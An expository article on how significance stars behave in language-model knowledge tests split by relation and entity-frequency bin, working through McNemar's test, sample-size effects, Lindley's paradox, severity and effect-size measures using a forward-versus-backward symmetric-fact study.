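# Statistical significance in language-model knowledge tests split by relation and frequency bin

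## How knowledge tests are split into relations and frequency bins

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, and it learns many facts about people, places and works in the process. Knowledge tests measure how many of those facts a model can state or confirm without looking anything up. Most tests start from a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Diego Maradona, sibling, Raul Maradona). The usual choice is Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain.

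Papers usually report accuracy separately for each relation, and often also by how frequently the entities appear in text. Each combination of a relation and a frequency range is a cell. Many papers also compare two conditions within every cell, such as the same fact with its two names in opposite orders, and star the differences that pass a statistical test. Cells can hold a few hundred facts or more than ten thousand, so a star may mark a large difference in one row and a very small one in the next.

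### From a stored fact to a question

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for turning database facts into questions in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, with a test named LAMA. For each relation, they wrote one template by hand, such as "X was born in Y". They then put each fact's subject in the first slot, blanked out the object and had the model fill the gap. They counted the fact as known if the model ranked the recorded object above every other word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. One template serves hundreds of facts, so a large test takes little work to build, but the results for a whole relation then depend on a single wording. Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings gave better or worse results for some relations, and they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

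Later test sets kept the same method but changed the form of the question. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) uses full questions, such as "What languages does Natalie Portman speak?", accepts alternative names for an answer and allows several answers to one question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, which measures the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses a complete sentence for each candidate answer and treats the one the model gives the highest probability as the model's choice.

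The published results for LAMA, KAMEL and PopQA are dated, since they come from models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but their design is still in use. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, which reuses PopQA's 16 relations and their templates, adds a paraphrase of each template, and asks about each subject under two or more names. This turns 14,672 facts into 61,120 questions.

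| Test set | Source | Relations | Size | Control on the size of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, Wikidata part | Petroni and colleagues | 41 | 34,039 facts | at most 1,000 facts per relation |
| PopQA | Mallen and colleagues | 16 | about 14,000 questions | sampling stopped at 2,000 facts per relation |
| KAMEL | Kalo and Fichtel | 234 | 46,800 test questions | 200 test questions per relation |
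| BEAR, larger variant | Wiland and colleagues | 78 | 40,916 facts | about the same number per relation |
| RedirectQA | Nishida and colleagues | 16 | 14,672 facts | fewer examples of the commonest kinds of name |

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the names of entities from a pool of 10,000, asked for every fact the model could supply, and checked the statements against reference texts. They avoided a fixed list of questions because it measures only what a test's designers thought to ask. However, the open format makes it harder to compare two conditions. Nobody knows in advance which facts a model will bring up, so the same fact may appear under one condition but not the other.

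### Why authors split the results

An average over relations hides large differences between them. BERT-large, the strongest model in the LAMA study, ranked the right word first for 74.5% of facts in one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% in many-to-many relations. Kalo and Fichtel's scores ranged from zero to 93% depending on the relation. Part of this spread arises because people write more about some kinds of fact than others. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, point out that an album's artist is often better known than its record label. Guessing also contributes. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the questions in LAMA's continent relation, so a program that always gave that answer would score 72% without any information about the places.

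Frequency matters because training data contains far more text about some entities than about others. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the popularity of the subject for almost every relation, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model they tried. On their 4,000 least popular questions, that model reached 19%, against 15% and 16% for two much smaller models, so the extra size helped little. The effect of popularity also depends on the relation. For "country", for example, accuracy was high at every level of popularity, probably because a subject's name often gives its country away.

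Researchers disagree about why models score lower on rare facts. One explanation is that smaller models have less capacity to memorise facts about rare entities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) builds on this idea, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, and uses accuracy in each tier to estimate how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) a closed model has. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) instead attributes the lower scores to recall. It compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages, and its results suggest that leading models store rare facts at nearly the rate of popular ones but retrieve fewer of those they have stored. Accuracy falls with rarity under both explanations, so there is still reason to use frequency bins, but a low score in a rare bin doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts.

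### One table in detail: the same fact, forward and backward

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model accepts a fact equally often when the two names in it are swapped. They used four symmetric relations (twinned towns, spouse, sibling and "borders with"), in which (A, relation, B) and (B, relation, A) state the same thing. The triples come from Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata. The forward question keeps the recorded order ("Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?"), and the backward question swaps the names.

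They measured frequency by counting how often each entity's names occur in Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection on which the research institute Ai2 trained its OLMo models. This is possible only when a developer publishes its training text, and easier substitutes can mislead. For example, the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata correlated only weakly with its count in Dolma (r = 0.29). About two-thirds of the entities occurred fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

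He et al. counted an entity as frequent if it had more than 100,000 mentions, and divided rarer entities into three bins: up to 1,000 mentions, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. In their high-to-low setting, the recorded subject is frequent and the object falls in one of the three bins. In the low-to-high setting, the subject is rare and the object is frequent. In the high-to-high setting, both are frequent. They left out pairs of rare entities because there were too few facts or the accuracies were too low to test. The number of facts in each cell is as follows.

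| Relation | High-to-low, 0–1K | High-to-low, 1K–10K | High-to-low, 10K–100K | Low-to-high, 0–1K | Low-to-high, 1K–10K | Low-to-high, 10K–100K | High-to-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinned towns | 894 | 1,667 | 3,383 | 934 | 1,674 | 3,465 | 11,103 |
| Spouse | 1,005 | 1,141 | 858 | 1,064 | 1,147 | 864 | 700 |
| Sibling | 1,707 | 887 | 744 | 1,711 | 881 | 752 | 754 |
| Borders with | 12,718 | 6,132 | 4,397 | 13,005 | 6,152 | 4,418 | 6,254 |

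The smallest cell has 700 facts and the largest 13,005. With fixed frequency ranges, a bin means the same thing for every relation, but the number of facts in it depends on the knowledge base. Nishida et al. instead split their data into 20 bins with about equal numbers of examples, which evens out the precision but makes the boundaries depend on the data. He et al. treat the high-to-low and low-to-high facts as separate sets because, they say, Wikidata5M typically records a symmetric link in only one direction. Yet the counts in the two settings nearly match in each cell, as they would if the database held many of the links in both directions.

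He and colleagues presented each fact to the models in two templates, a question to answer with "Yes" or "No" and a statement to label "True" or "False". The four models were OLMo2-32B and OLMo2-13B from Ai2, Llama3.1-8B from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, all further trained to follow instructions. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely next word, so the answers involved no random sampling. He and colleagues varied the names of both entities, creating up to 36 versions per fact, and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "Yes" or "True" to any version.

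Four relations, three frequency bins and two settings give 24 rows, and the high-to-high setting adds four, for 28. With two templates, there are 56 tests per model and 224 across the four models. Each is a McNemar's test, which suits paired data because it uses only the facts whose verdict changed between the forward and backward questions.

He and colleagues conclude that models accept a fact more readily when the frequent entity comes first. Models do better on the forward question in the high-to-low setting and on the backward question in the low-to-high setting, and the gap tends to shrink as the rarer entity becomes more common. None of the 32 tests reached significance where both entities are frequent. They suggest the likely cause is the training text, in which well-known entities tend to be subjects and subjects tend to come first.

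"Borders with" does not fit this account well. In its rarest high-to-low cell, Llama3.1-8B accepted 41.2% of the forward questions and 46.0% of the backward ones, a three-star difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. In Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), lead author Yuan He goes beyond the paper's tests and interprets the inconsistency as revealing gaps in semantic reasoning. He may be right, but comparing two accuracies can only show that they differ.

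He and colleagues report the number of facts and both accuracies in every row of their tables, which helps readers who want to look beyond the significance stars. They don't report how many facts changed from correct to incorrect and how many changed the other way, which are the two numbers the test uses.

### The statistical terms

One cell combines the spouse relation in the high-to-low setting with the rarest bin, the question template and OLMo2-32B. It contains 1,005 facts. The model accepted 713 of them (70.9%) in the forward direction and 452 (45.0%) in the backward direction, a gap of 261 facts, or 26 percentage points.

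These counts are exact, but the 1,005 couples represent others like them, and a different selection would have given somewhat different accuracies. Estimating this uncertainty helps readers judge whether the gap could be due to chance in the selection.

The **null hypothesis** is that no true difference exists. In this cell, it means that a fact whose verdict changes with the order of the names is equally likely to change in either direction. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions held. For the spouse cell, it is less than one in a billion billion, however the verdicts changed from fact to fact. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, the p-value cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

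The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent facts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.4 points for the forward accuracy and 1.6 for the backward one. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many facts. For the gap between the two accuracies, the standard error also depends on how many facts were marked correct in one direction and wrong in the other. He and colleagues do not report that number, but the two accuracies limit it, so the standard error must lie between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

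The usual 95% **confidence interval** extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The interval for forward accuracy is about 68% to 74%. For the gap, even the largest possible standard error gives an interval of about 21 to 31 points, so the order of the names clearly affects this model's accuracy in this cell.

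A **false positive** is a significant result where no true difference exists. At the common threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty cells with no true difference will produce one. **Power** is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and it grows with the size of the true gap and the number of facts. If the true gap is one point and one fact in five changes verdict with the order of the names, a cell of 1,005 facts would show a significant difference about 11% of the time, and a cell of 13,005 facts about 72% of the time.

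One **star** marks a p-value under 0.05, two stars a p-value under 0.01 and three a p-value under 0.001, while NS ("not significant") marks the rest. He and colleagues follow this convention, whose thresholds are customary. Because the scale stops at three stars, the spouse cell, whose p-value is at least fifteen orders of magnitude below 0.001, gets the same mark as a cell that barely passes that threshold.

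## What a significance star says when a cell holds thousands of facts

In He and colleagues' results for OLMo2-13B, a gap of 0.9 points between forward and backward questions has three stars, while a gap of 3.0 points has only one. The smaller gap is in the rarest high-to-low bin of "borders with", where the model accepted 3.1% of the forward questions and 2.2% of the backward ones. The larger gap is for sibling facts whose rarer name has 10,000 to 100,000 mentions, where the model accepted 63.8% forward and 60.8% backward. The stars differ partly because the "borders with" cell has 12,718 facts and the sibling cell has 744, and partly because of how often the model changed its verdict when the two names were swapped.

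### A test built on changed verdicts

Each fact gets two verdicts, one for each order of the names, so it belongs to one of four groups.

| Number of facts | Accepted backward | Rejected backward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted forward | *a* | *b* |
| Rejected forward | *c* | *d* |

Forward accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and backward accuracy is (*a* + *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of facts in the cell, so the gap between them is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Facts the model accepted in both orders cancel out, and facts it rejected in both orders are in neither numerator, so only the discordant pairs, *b* and *c*, can show which order did better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the same test to compare two ways of scoring a model's grammar.

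Under the null hypothesis, each discordant fact is like a fair coin toss between *b* and *c*. After *b* + *c* tosses, the variance of *b* is (*b* + *c*)/4. The difference *b* − *c* equals 2*b* − (*b* + *c*), so its variance is four times as large, which is *b* + *c*. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), and squaring that gives the chi-square statistic:

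χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

McNemar's test comes from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). A chi-square above 3.84 gets one star, above 6.63 two, and above 10.83 three.

The same counts give the standard error of the gap. If each fact scores +1 when it belongs to *b*, −1 when it belongs to *c* and 0 otherwise, the gap is the average score. Its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about √(*b* + *c*)/*n* when the gap is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an equivalent formula for two models that answer the same questions, which starts from the two separate standard errors and subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between the models' scores. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the paired test typically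 needed less than half as many questions as a test that ignores the pairing.

The chi-square formula is an approximation that works poorly when few facts are discordant. In that case one can add up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If six facts changed verdict, all in the same direction, the chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. With five facts it is 0.063, so under this exact test a cell with fewer than six discordant facts cannot get a star. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, tested whether an AI agent does better with written reflections on its earlier attempts, and one of their results falls exactly at this limit. On 51 database questions, the reflections corrected six answers and spoiled none (p = 0.031). On another test they corrected ten and spoiled two (p = 0.039). *Consistency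 Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that on a test of 60 tasks, six changes in one direction amount to 10 percentage points, and a method that truly improved 5% of tasks would reach significance only 7.9% of the time.

The exact test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. At a nominal 5%, the exact version's false-positive rate was at most 3.7%, while the plain chi-square version's reached 5.4%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed under 5% in every scenario.

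The chi-square and exact versions of the test usually agree in large cells, but a result can fall near a significance threshold at any cell size. Kotawala gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the chi-square version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054.

### How small a gap a large cell can detect

Let *g* be the true gap and *s* the share of the *n* facts that are discordant. Then *b* − *c* is about *ng* and *b* + *c* is about *ns*, so *z* is about *g*√*n*/√*s*. If *g* and *s* stay fixed, *z* grows with the square root of the number of facts, so a cell four times as large has twice the *z*. With enough facts, any nonzero gap will pass any threshold.

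The p-value shrinks much faster than *z* grows. Shalizi (2015), in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*, shows that it falls exponentially with sample size, at a rate that depends on the square of the effect. When 10% of facts are discordant, the p-value for a one-point gap falls roughly tenfold with every 4,600 extra facts, while a three-point gap produces the same drop with only about 500.

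Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gap detectable in a cell. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 (for the threshold) and 0.84 (for the power). The next table assumes that 10% of facts are discordant and gives all gaps in percentage points.

| Facts in the cell | Smallest observed gap that earns one star | Smallest true gap detected with 80% power | Smallest observed gap that earns three stars |
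|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 12,718 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The one-star column is lower than the 80% column because sampling moves the observed gap up or down, so a true gap exactly at the one-star limit would get a star only about half the time.

The discordant share matters as much as the number of facts. If it doubles to 20%, every gap in the table grows by about 40%. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions. Among the top ten models, one adjacent pair differed by 0.91 points and another by 0.86. Detecting the 0.91-point gap with 80% power took about 4,600 questions, while the 0.86-point gap took about 13,100 because the models in that pair disagreed on many more questions.

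### Working back from published accuracies

The published accuracies limit what the unpublished *b* and *c* can be. The difference *b* − *c* is the forward count minus the backward count. The sum *b* + *c* has an upper bound, because *b* cannot exceed the number of facts accepted forward and *c* cannot exceed the number accepted backward:

*b* + *c* ≤ forward count + backward count

The largest possible sum gives the smallest possible chi-square. In the "borders with" cell, 3.1% and 2.2% of 12,718 facts are about 394 and 280, so the difference is about 114 and the sum is at most about 674. The chi-square is therefore at least about 19. It would still be about 15 if the unrounded accuracies were 3.05% and 2.25%, the least favourable values consistent with rounding. Both figures exceed 10.83, the threshold for three stars, so the accuracies alone are enough to justify the stars. The standard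 error is at most 0.2 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points.

In the sibling cell, the accuracies fit only one pair of counts, 475 and 452, so the difference is 23 facts. The bound above doesn't help here because the two counts add up to more than the 744 facts in the cell. The rejections give a better bound. Every discordant fact was rejected in exactly one order, and there were 269 forward and 292 backward rejections, so at most 561 facts are discordant. The chi-square could then be anything from 0.9 to 23, which covers every mark from NS to three stars. The published star narrows this range to between 3.84 and 6.63, which requires 81 to 137 discordant facts, or 11% to 18% of the cell. In the "borders with" cell, at most about 5% are discordant.

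The next table shows the same method applied to six high-to-low cells for OLMo2-13B with the question template. The first three numeric columns after cell size are in percent or percentage points.

| Cell | Facts | Forward | Backward | Gap | Lowest possible chi-square | Published mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse, 0–1K | 1,005 | 33.7 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 76 | *** |
| Borders with, 0–1K | 12,718 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 19 | *** |
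| Borders with, 1K–10K | 6,132 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | * |
| Sibling, 0–1K | 1,707 | 40.8 | 37.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | ** |
| Borders with, 10K–100K | 4,397 | 29.6 | 28.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | * |
| Sibling, 10K–100K | 744 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 | * |

Gaps of 19.1 points and 0.9 points both have three stars. Readers can use the bound to check a star only where the gap is large or where both accuracies are close to 0% or 100%. Elsewhere, they have to trust the reported star.

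A large cell doesn't guarantee a star. In the same cell of 12,718 facts, OLMo2-32B accepted 14.7% forward and 14.1% backward, a gap of 0.6 points that was not significant. For this gap to miss significance, the model must have accepted more than 1,000 facts in only one direction, compared with fewer than 700 for the smaller model.

OLMo2-13B rejected at least 12,000 of the "borders with" facts in both orders. Removing 10,000 of these would raise the gap from 0.9 points to 4.2 but leave the chi-square unchanged. So the number of facts in a cell that a model rejects in both orders affects the size of the gap but not the chi-square.

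Publishing *b* and *c* would remove the guesswork, and some recent papers do. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle passages that conflict with their stored knowledge, lists the discordant counts for its prompt comparisons. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising people, places and other entities from reminiscences, prints them beside each chi-square. In one of its comparisons, GPT-4o alone was right on 892 items and Llama 8B alone on 203, for a gap of 14.9 points and a chi-square of 432. Its comparison of open and closed settings had a similar gap of 12.5 points, but the counts were 1,204 and 626, and the chi-square was only 182.

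### The argument that a large sample only confirms what was known

Researchers have long complained that large samples make statistical significance too easy to reach. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, traces this complaint to the statistician Joseph Berkson, who wrote in 1938 that a chi-square test with some 200,000 observations will always come out significant. Berkson concluded that if researchers know the result in advance, "it is no test at all". Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000, and found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

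The argument has four steps:

1. Two conditions that differ at all will differ in accuracy by some amount, so the exact null hypothesis is false before anyone collects data.
2. If the true gap is anything but zero, the chance of a significant result approaches 100% as the number of facts grows.
3. In a large enough cell, a significant result was therefore certain from the start.
4. A result that was certain from the start is not evidence of anything new.

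Shalizi proves the claim about growing samples for any test whose error rates both go to zero as data accumulate, but the proof doesn't give the cell size required. With 10% of facts discordant, a true gap of 0.1 points would need about 785,000 facts for 80% power, over 60 times as many as the largest cells here. He et al. ran 16 tests on their two largest cells, the rarest "borders with" bins in the two settings, and eleven were significant. Significance was likely at that size but not certain, so the third step fails for this table, though it would hold for a table with millions of facts per cell.

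The claim that the exact null is always false also has exceptions, such as when a model is compared with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test on two samples from the same model, where any difference must come from chance. If far more than 5% of the results in such a test are significant, the method is faulty.

Symmetric relations can be another exception. Suppose a database records a link twice, as (A, borders with, B) and as (B, borders with, A). The forward question for one entry is then the backward question for the other. If the model accepts only one of the two questions, one entry falls in *b* and the other in *c*, and together they add nothing to the gap. This can happen when both entities are frequent, because both entries fall in the same cell. It can't happen in the high-to-low setting, because the reversed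 entry belongs to the low-to-high setting. If all links came in such pairs, the gap would be zero whatever the model did, apart from any differences in the versions of the names. Wikidata5M probably holds many links twice, so this cancellation may explain much of why none of the 32 tests on pairs of frequent entities reached significance. Those tests are therefore weak evidence that the order of two frequent names doesn't matter.

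Even if the gap is certainly not zero, a significant result is good evidence of its direction, which researchers usually don't know in advance. The only false claim a test can then make is the wrong direction, which happens in at most 2.5% of tests at the 0.05 threshold. For example, the largest "borders with" cells gave 11 significant results. Three, all from OLMo2-13B, went in the direction that He and colleagues predicted, and the other eight, from Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, went the opposite way.

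Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that when a theory predicts only a direction, the chance of a significant result in that direction approaches one half as the study becomes more precise, even if the theory is worthless. A success then at most doubles the odds in the theory's favour. In physics, according to Meehl, theories usually predict a number, so more precise measurements make the prediction harder to match. Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, replied with a "good-enough principle", which replaces the exact value with a range of values close enough to it, much like a margin.

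By Meehl's argument, a gap in the predicted direction in any single cell, such as one for "borders with", is only weak evidence for the theory about frequent subjects. The pattern across the other three relations is much stronger evidence. Leaving aside pairs of frequent entities, 142 of the 144 tests on twinned towns, spouses and siblings had gaps in the predicted direction, and the two exceptions were not significant. Chance would be very unlikely to produce this pattern if the tests were independent, but they are far from independent, since they cover only three relations and reuse the same facts across two templates and four models.

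### Lindley's paradox and stricter thresholds

In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley described a conflict between p-values and Bayesian statistics, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. As the sample grows, the same p-value can go from being Bayesian evidence against the null hypothesis to being evidence for it.

For example, suppose that 10% of facts are discordant, and that the gap is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the result has a p-value of exactly 0.05.

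- In a cell of 500 facts, the observed gap is 2.8 points, and the data are 1.6 times as probable if there is a real gap.
- In a cell of 12,718 facts, the observed gap is 0.5 points, and the data are 2.6 times as probable if the gap is zero.
- In a cell of 100,000 facts, the observed gap is 0.2 points, and the data are about 7 times as probable if the gap is zero.

This is because a real gap would probably be larger than half a point. The exact ratios depend on the 5-point assumption, and a narrower curve would weaken the effect. The 0.9-point gap in "borders with" passes this check easily. Even with the lowest chi-square that rounding allows, the data are more than 80 times as probable under a real gap as under no gap.

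Lindley's paradox and the argument that the null is always false cannot both apply to the same cell, because the paradox assumes a real chance that the gap is exactly zero. Anyone who thinks an exact zero is impossible has no reason to weigh the evidence for it, so the better question is how large the gap is.

A common response to both problems is to lower the threshold as the sample grows. Erich Lehmann proposed this in 1958, arguing that the threshold should take account of the test's power. If 10% of facts are discordant, a true gap of 2 points would almost always get three stars in a cell of 12,718 facts, so a strict threshold loses almost no power there. In a cell of 744 facts, requiring three stars instead of one would cut the chance of detecting that gap from about 41% to 6%. Spanos lists one such scale, which falls from 0.05 at 100 observations to 0.01 at 500, 0.001 at 1,000 and 0.0001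 at 10,000. I. J. Good suggested in 1982 multiplying the p-value by √(*n*/100) instead, capping the result at 0.5.

Neither rule makes the stars a better guide to size. The sibling cell's p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, so its 3.0-point gap does not meet the scale's threshold, and Good's correction raises the p-value to between 0.03 and 0.14. The 0.9-point gap in "borders with" has a p-value below 0.0001, which Good's correction raises to 0.001 at most. Stricter thresholds would remove stars from many tiny gaps in large cells, but the smaller of these two gaps would still be marked as more significant. Spanos also rejects such rules as ad hoc.

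### Asking how large a gap the data support

Spanos favours an alternative called severity, which he developed with the philosopher Deborah Mayo. It measures how well the data behind a significant result support a gap of a given size. The claim that the gap is at least *g* has high severity if a true gap of only *g* would probably have produced a smaller result than the observed one. At a severity of 0.8, the "borders with" data support a gap of at least 0.7 points. The sibling data support a gap of at least 1.8 points, even if they contain as many discordant facts as their star allows, so the data with fewer stars support the larger minimum gap.

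The answer depends on how much severity one requires. At a severity of 0.977, or about two standard errors, the "borders with" data support a gap of at least about 0.5 points. The lower limit for the sibling data is between zero and 0.7 points, depending on the unpublished discordant count. The larger cell gives a firmer lower limit, but the smaller cell probably has the larger gap.

Spanos also applies severity to a published economic study with 24.7 million observations, an estimate of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.002. At a severity of 0.977, the supported effect is practically zero, which Spanos attributes to the large sample. But at that severity, the supported effect is practically zero for any estimate two standard errors from zero, including one from a cell of 500 facts. The calculation shows that the result was barely significant but reveals little about sample size.

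In these examples, the severity limits match the lower end of an ordinary one-sided confidence interval, although Spanos interprets them differently. Shalizi recommends a simpler method, which is to always report a confidence interval beside the p-value. An interval distinguishes a tiny gap that is almost certainly real from a poorly measured gap that may be large, which a star does not. Severity limits and confidence intervals both rely on the standard error, which will be too small if the facts in a cell depend on one another.

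## When a difference is large enough to matter

In the rarest high-to-low bin, OLMo2-13B's gaps of 0.9 points for "borders with" and 19.1 points for spouses both have three stars and are almost certainly real. To judge whether either gap matters, a reader needs a measure of its size and a standard to compare it with.

### Measures of size

The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points. Dividing 100 by the gap gives the average number of facts a user must ask about to gain one extra acceptance by putting the frequent name first. That number is about 111 for "borders with" and 5 for spouses. Medicine uses the same calculation to describe treatments. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied it to language models inside scaffolds, which are programs that split up or repeat a model's work. One scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one answer in 14.

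The **ratio of accuracies** divides forward accuracy by backward accuracy. The **odds ratio** does the same with odds, which are the accepted share divided by the rejected share, *p*/(1 − *p*). The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a further measure, **Cohen's h**:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula for Cohen's *h* stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies vary less by chance. With two independent samples of a fixed size, a given *h* is therefore about equally easy to detect at any accuracy. Cohen suggested calling an *h* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

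The next table applies these measures to four high-to-low cells for OLMo2-13B with the question template.

| Cell | Forward (%) | Backward (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borders with, 0–1K | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.06 |
| Sibling, 10K–100K | 63.8 | 60.8 | 3.0 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| Twinned towns, 0–1K | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 0.11 |
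| Spouse, 0–1K | 33.7 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 2.31 | 2.97 | 0.45 |

Ratios make small differences look large when accuracy is near zero. The ratio for twinned towns is almost as high as the ratio for spouses, although the difference for spouses is eleven times as large. A paper could truthfully report that OLMo2-13B accepts 41% more "borders with" facts in the forward order, when the gain is nine facts in a thousand. If accuracy started at 50%, the same gain would be an increase of under 2%.

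Ratios of small numbers are also unstable. The twinned-towns accuracies correspond to 29 facts accepted forward and 13 backward, so four more backward acceptances would have cut the ratio from 2.2 to 1.7. He et al. plot ratios for only two relations, chosen because the models' higher accuracies there give "more stable and meaningful ratios".

The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. For "borders with", the ratio of rejection rates, 97.8% to 96.9%, is only 1.01. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting rejections instead simply inverts it. But it still doesn't show the starting rate. An odds ratio of 1.42 is a gap of 0.9 points in this cell, but would be nearly 9 points for a model that started at 50%.

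Cohen's h gives the "borders with" and sibling cells the same value, although one gap is three times the other in percentage points. The right measure depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more answers a change of wording would yield, but testing a theory that rare names cut acceptance by a fixed proportion requires a ratio.

### The split of discordant pairs

Unlike these measures, the split of discordant pairs uses the pairing of the facts. It is the share of changed verdicts that favour the forward order, *b*/(*b* + *c*), where 50% means that the changes cancel out. The published accuracies imply that this share was at least 58% for "borders with" and at least 70% for spouses.

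Two models with similar accuracy can still differ on many questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original, the median share of changed answers was about five times the median accuracy gap. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

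The split and the gap therefore measure different things. Changes that cancel out do not affect the total number of correct answers, but they matter to somebody who relies on the answer to one particular question.

### Existing, being large and changing a decision

Bakker, Cai and colleagues, in *Beyond small, medium, or large*, quote three questions the statistician Roger Kirk asked in 2001: whether an effect is real, how large it is, and whether it is large enough to be useful. A significance star helps answer only whether the effect is real, and a confidence interval helps answer how large it is. Usefulness also depends on costs and alternatives, which a table of accuracies does not include.

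The size of a difference doesn't always determine whether it matters. The spouse gap is real and large, but it makes no difference to a user who asks about every couple in both orders and accepts either "Yes". A gap of 0.9 points is small, but a user who already knows which name is more frequent can put it first with no extra effort, so there is no reason not to.

*On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (Sorrenti and Miranskyy, 2026) compares three limits on input length for models trained to label the parts of web-server log entries. Each limit had roughly 935,000 results, far more than any cell here. Every pairwise difference was significant after a correction for multiple tests, but every effect size was negligible by a common convention (a rank correlation *r* below 0.1).

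The average error rose from 0.15 with the shortest limit to 0.19 with the longest, an increase of about a quarter, while the median stayed at 0.10. The longer inputs did worse mainly on a minority of entries. The rank-based measure gives little weight to the size of those errors, so the label "negligible" may understate the difference. Shorter inputs are the practical choice either way, because longer ones also take much more computing time.

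### The case for tiny effects, and the reply

In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's batting skill explains only about 0.3% of the variance in the result of a single turn at bat, but skill clearly matters over a season. *Meaningful Associations Redux* cites this example and argues that small effects can be important when they reach many people, when the outcome is as serious as death, or when they add up over time. It also cites aspirin, whose correlation with heart attacks is only about 0.03. Aspirin is cheap and has few risks, so even a small benefit justifies taking it.

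Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, accept that small effects can matter but want evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument, in each case. Otherwise people could defend any small effect by citing aspirin, which helps prevent heart attacks even though the correlation is low. They point out that the correlation is low because most people who take aspirin would never have had a heart attack, just as a bulletproof vest has little effect on average survival when most of its wearers never get shot.

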